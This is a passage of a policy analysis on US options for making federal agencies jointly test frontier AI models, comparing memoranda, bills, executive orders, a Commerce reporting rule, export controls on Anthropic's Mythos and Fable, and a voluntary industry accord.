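The easiest argument for an MOU is that it is faster than legislation. Commerce completed the 2024 memorandum 297 days after Luján introduced his first bill to require one, and more than two years later Congress had still not passed either version. Obernolte himself called the process "frustratingly slow." But there is little public evidence that the memorandum has led to cooperation, and a statute that sets deadlines could still achieve more than an agreement that has none, even if it passes later.

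The new majority may not speed up legislation. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every Democrat voted in favor, a bill would still need four Republican senators to pass, and about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House to override a veto. Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so he could well veto a bill like Gottheimer's. A bill requiring agencies to sign an MOU would be much easier for him to accept.

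Critics also worry that detailed statutes will become outdated as technology changes. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replies that the FRONTIER Act licenses organizations to judge whether a company's plan is adequate, and leaves technical standards out of the statute. That is a good answer for most of the bill, but its thresholds are less flexible. The under secretary can raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but cannot lower it. If better algorithms let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the act to cover that model.

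An order to sign an MOU carries less of this risk, because the agencies still write most of the text. The 2025 TEST AI Act also requires them to reassess the MOU every two years. But Congress names the parties, and the NSA would not be among them, so DOE and Commerce would still have to bring it in by agreement.

Money is a more serious problem for the bills that codify the center. Congress authorized $93.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, but it appropriated no more than $10 million for the center in 2026. If a new law authorized $100 million, Congress could again appropriate much less. Congress already funds the center without an authorization, so the center's budget depends on the appropriation, though supporters can argue that an authorization gives the committees that control spending a target and a reason to meet it. The worst outcome would be a law that gave the center a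 long list of required tasks while its budget stayed at $10 million. The center might then have to neglect joint tests with DOE, which would still be voluntary, to meet its legal deadlines.

The fiercest dispute is over state laws, which a federal statute can preempt, or override. The June draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, for a period of three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill died after the White House opposed it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes him saying at a December debate, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)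 reports a different complaint from a safety group, that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

At the same debate, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt new state duties only on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Even this narrower preemption would affect the core of frontier safety laws in California, New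 York and Illinois.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would remain in force. This addresses the states' main complaint, but companies could still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws is stricter when one requires faster incident reports and the other requires tougher audits.

The TEST AI Acts do not preempt any state law, and the House Science Committee approved the center's bill with no votes against it. In September, Obernolte suggested combining that bill with the FRONTIER Act. This might win the package more supporters, but it could also leave the center without a statute or a larger budget while Congress argues about state law.

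## Using executive orders and rules

Without a new law from Congress, a president can order agencies to test AI models together, and an agency can impose duties on AI companies if an existing statute gives it the power. Since 2023 presidents have issued several such orders, but most left companies free to refuse. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule that would have required reports from AI developers, but apparently never finished it.

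### What a president can order

Department heads serve at the president's pleasure, so he can tell them to cooperate and dismiss them if they don't. He can also choose the lead agency and set a deadline, which DOE and Commerce mostly avoided doing in their 2024 memorandum.

Like an MOU, an executive order provides no money. The White House's June 2026 order on frontier models is "subject to the availability of appropriations." If the president told DOE to give the center a month on a supercomputer, DOE could no longer cite other priorities as a reason to refuse, but someone would still have to find an appropriation that covered the work.

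The president also has no general power to give orders to private companies. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who wants to bind an AI company normally needs a statute that lets him or one of his departments do it.

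| Directive or body | Joint work for agencies | Duties on companies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | NIST and DOE build testing environments | Reports to Commerce, under an older statute | Revoked January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | The center, DOE and the NSA test models and share results | None | Rescinded June 2026 |
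| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The center evaluates models with national security agencies | None | Current policy, without legal force |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The Treasury, NSA and CISA set up cyber benchmarks and a framework for early access to models | None | In force |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Defense, energy and intelligence agencies share AI models and plan computing facilities | Only through contracts | In force |
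| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Senior officials coordinate policy and write a report | None | Report due in early 2027 |

### The directives since 2023

Biden's 2023 executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supplies. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the order as having imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, but it did so only indirectly, through Commerce. According to the Biden White House, Commerce was using the act to demand information from developers by the end of January 2024.

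The October 2024 national security memorandum bound only agencies, and the tests it ordered depended on developers' consent. NSPM-11 rescinds it along with "associated guidance," so the more detailed instructions that accompanied it no longer apply either. The new memorandum gave White House officials until early September 2026 to work with the Pentagon, DOE and the intelligence agencies on plans for advanced computing facilities, including a "test range" for national security uses of AI. The agencies had another month to start exchanging AI data and models, and to form partnerships with willing companies that could include joint red-teaming.

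The NSA and the director of national intelligence also had to send the White House a set of standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The memorandum doesn't name a role for the center in this task, so the government could end up with one set from the NSA and another from NIST. An MOU between the two agencies would be an easy way to decide which methods apply when.

NSPM-11 affects companies mainly through their contracts. For example, it requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies with national security systems must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include testing. An agency could therefore keep evaluating a company's model after it stops buying the company's other products.

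The AI Action Plan, which Trump requested in his January 2025 order (reproduced by CustomsMobile), is a set of recommendations. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government. The plan recommends that the center evaluate frontier models with other agencies and hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies can compare their methods. Officials are not legally required to follow this advice, but NIST has cited the plan in support of several of the center's joint projects.

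Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order, has tighter deadlines. Within 30 days, the Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director and form a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. CISA had to issue directives on cyber defense, which bind civilian agencies but not AI developers. The framework for early access to models was due on 1 August. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, the administration had cut the access period from 90 days to 30, but people in the industry still feared that the voluntary system would become mandatory.

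Companies may feel pressure to join even without a legal duty, because the government and the developer together choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that the government might ask those partners for sensitive information and continuing collaboration.

Three days after the August deadline, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller companies were unhappy about the unpublished framework. They hadn't read the rules, which made it hard to plan a release around them.

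### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. By early November he had formally established it, according to a White House statement quoted by ABC News. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that names three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management. The group has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. If the period began on the day of the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

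The task force is also to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. It can recommend this requirement but cannot impose it.

Trump said in the announcement that the four leaders would report directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, so they could get a quick decision in a dispute between departments. But none of the four comes from Commerce or DOE, so officials who need help with the 2024 memorandum would first have to interest people from other agencies. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and a later president could indeed dissolve the force as easily as Trump created it.

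### How Commerce tried to make a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the steps most agencies follow to make rules. The best example for AI is the reporting rule that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. BIS administers export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military.

An agency first needs authority from a statute. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president, or a department acting for him, require information from companies to carry out the act. BIS argued that the government needed to know how capable, safe and reliable the most advanced models were before counting on them for national defense. A critic could reply that Congress meant the section for finding out whether factories could supply the military, not for supervising the safety of chatbots.

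The agency then publishes its proposal, usually after a White House office has reviewed it if the rule is important. The BIS draft covered any US company that was doing one of two things or planned to do so within six months:

- training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations;
- acquiring, building or owning a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second between its machines.

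The two thresholds roughly match. A cluster at the threshold would need about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to qualify.

Those companies would have notified BIS every quarter and then had 30 days to answer its questions. The questions would have covered training plans, red-teaming results, and how the company protected its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The rule would not have required a company to hand over a model, so if a developer reported that its testers had found a chemical weapons risk, the center and DOE would still have needed the developer's permission to check.

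The next step is public comment. The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the usual procedure but requires a comment period of at least 30 days, and BIS accepted comments for 30 days, until 11 October. A company could have argued, for example, that the threshold was too low or that quarterly reports would put its secrets at risk. An agency has to consider serious objections like these, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important problem.

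The agency then publishes a final rule with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Major rules generally cannot take effect for 60 days, which gives Congress time to consider canceling them. BIS does not seem to have published a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order 101 days after the comment period closed, which removed the instruction behind the proposal. Section 705 did not depend on that order, so a later administration could try again. It would first have to check that Congress had renewed the section, which was due to expire on 30 September 2025.

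Finally, a company can challenge the rule in court. Judges ask whether the agency had the power to issue it, followed the right procedure and explained its decision reasonably. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The reporting rule would have been at some risk because it depended on a broad reading of an old law. If it had survived, anyone who willfully refused to report could have faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

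### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 Commerce used a much faster way to bind a company. Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, wherever located, could have access to Mythos or Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals.

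Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS notify one company confidentially that it now needs a license to export something. BIS does not have to publish a draft or wait for comments, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its ordinary court review. Courts can still hear some claims, such as that an agency clearly exceeded its powers.

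The legal dispute is mostly about the meaning of "release." Under export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it. But people who use Fable type a question and read an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this is enough. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the rules on releases inside the country do not cover compiled programs. The regulation that Commerce cited also concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, whereas the letter covered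 foreign nationals in general.

The courts don't seem to have settled any of this before the controls ended. In late June, Commerce let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had by then committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

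Agencies did little formal coordination. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer describes the decision as resulting from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The center's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and he met Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks the following week. The center also had little part in the administration's decisions to delay and later approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

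Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a "blunt tool." A better procedure could have given the secretary better information, though the tool would have been just as blunt. BIS could agree with the center and DOE to request a written technical opinion, due within 48 hours, before it restricts a model. In an emergency, the secretary could still act first and read the opinion afterwards.

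### The White House accord

By late September the administration had moved from compulsion to what Trump called "self-policing." On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes layers of protection that start with internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical threats and on unauthorized access to systems by models. A company team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor reviews them, and the board has oversight.

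At the meeting on 3 December, the companies also committed to having minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. CNA reported that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor any of this. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, is not among the six signers.

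In June, Anthropic needed Commerce's permission to offer two of its main products to foreigners, including its own foreign staff. It would face no direct legal penalty for ignoring the September accord, but the accord could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Someone suing a developer after an accident, for example, might argue that a careful company would have hired an auditor.

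### Arguments about orders and rules

Executive orders are quick to issue but easy to reverse. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months and the October 2024 memorandum about nineteen, while the memorandum between DOE and Commerce has apparently outlasted both. Some ideas return in later orders. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called parts of Trump's June order "a rehash" of proposals in Biden's 2023 order, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. Warner is a political opponent of Trump, but both presidents did want the government to learn about dangerous capabilities from developers. The reversal still delayed this work, with more than sixteen months between the revocation of Biden's order and the new order.

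A rule is not always safer from reversal than a memorandum. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put some model weights under export controls, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May. An agency must normally give reasons for rescinding a rule, but a court examines those reasons only if someone sues.

Rules can bind companies, but they are slow and need authority from Congress. Commerce took 317 days after Biden's order just to publish its reporting proposal. The same department restricted Anthropic with a single letter, however, so the speed depends largely on the statute. Congress could let an agency issue an interim rule on dangerous models immediately and take comments afterwards. That would be better than more letters, because other companies could read the rule and object to it. Slow rulemaking has the same advantage, since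 it would have let the small companies that complained about the unpublished framework in August see a proposed rule and comment on it.

The hardest problem is keeping developers' trust, because they may stop giving the center access to models without safeguards if they expect the results to reach officials who can take a product off the market. The center's tests apparently had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, but another developer's lawyers might not want to risk having its test results lead to a restriction.

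Regulators in other industries test products, and ABC News gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. The center cannot buy an unreleased model the way that agency can buy a car from a dealer. Congress could require developers to provide one, which would make their willingness matter less, but a company forced to do so might still withhold the internal notes that show testers where to look.

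Aviation offers a more promising answer. Since 1976 pilots have reported mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports with the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The arrangement began with a memorandum of agreement between the two agencies. The center and BIS could do something similar by agreeing on a list of findings serious enough for the center to pass on, and showing it to companies before they hand over a model.
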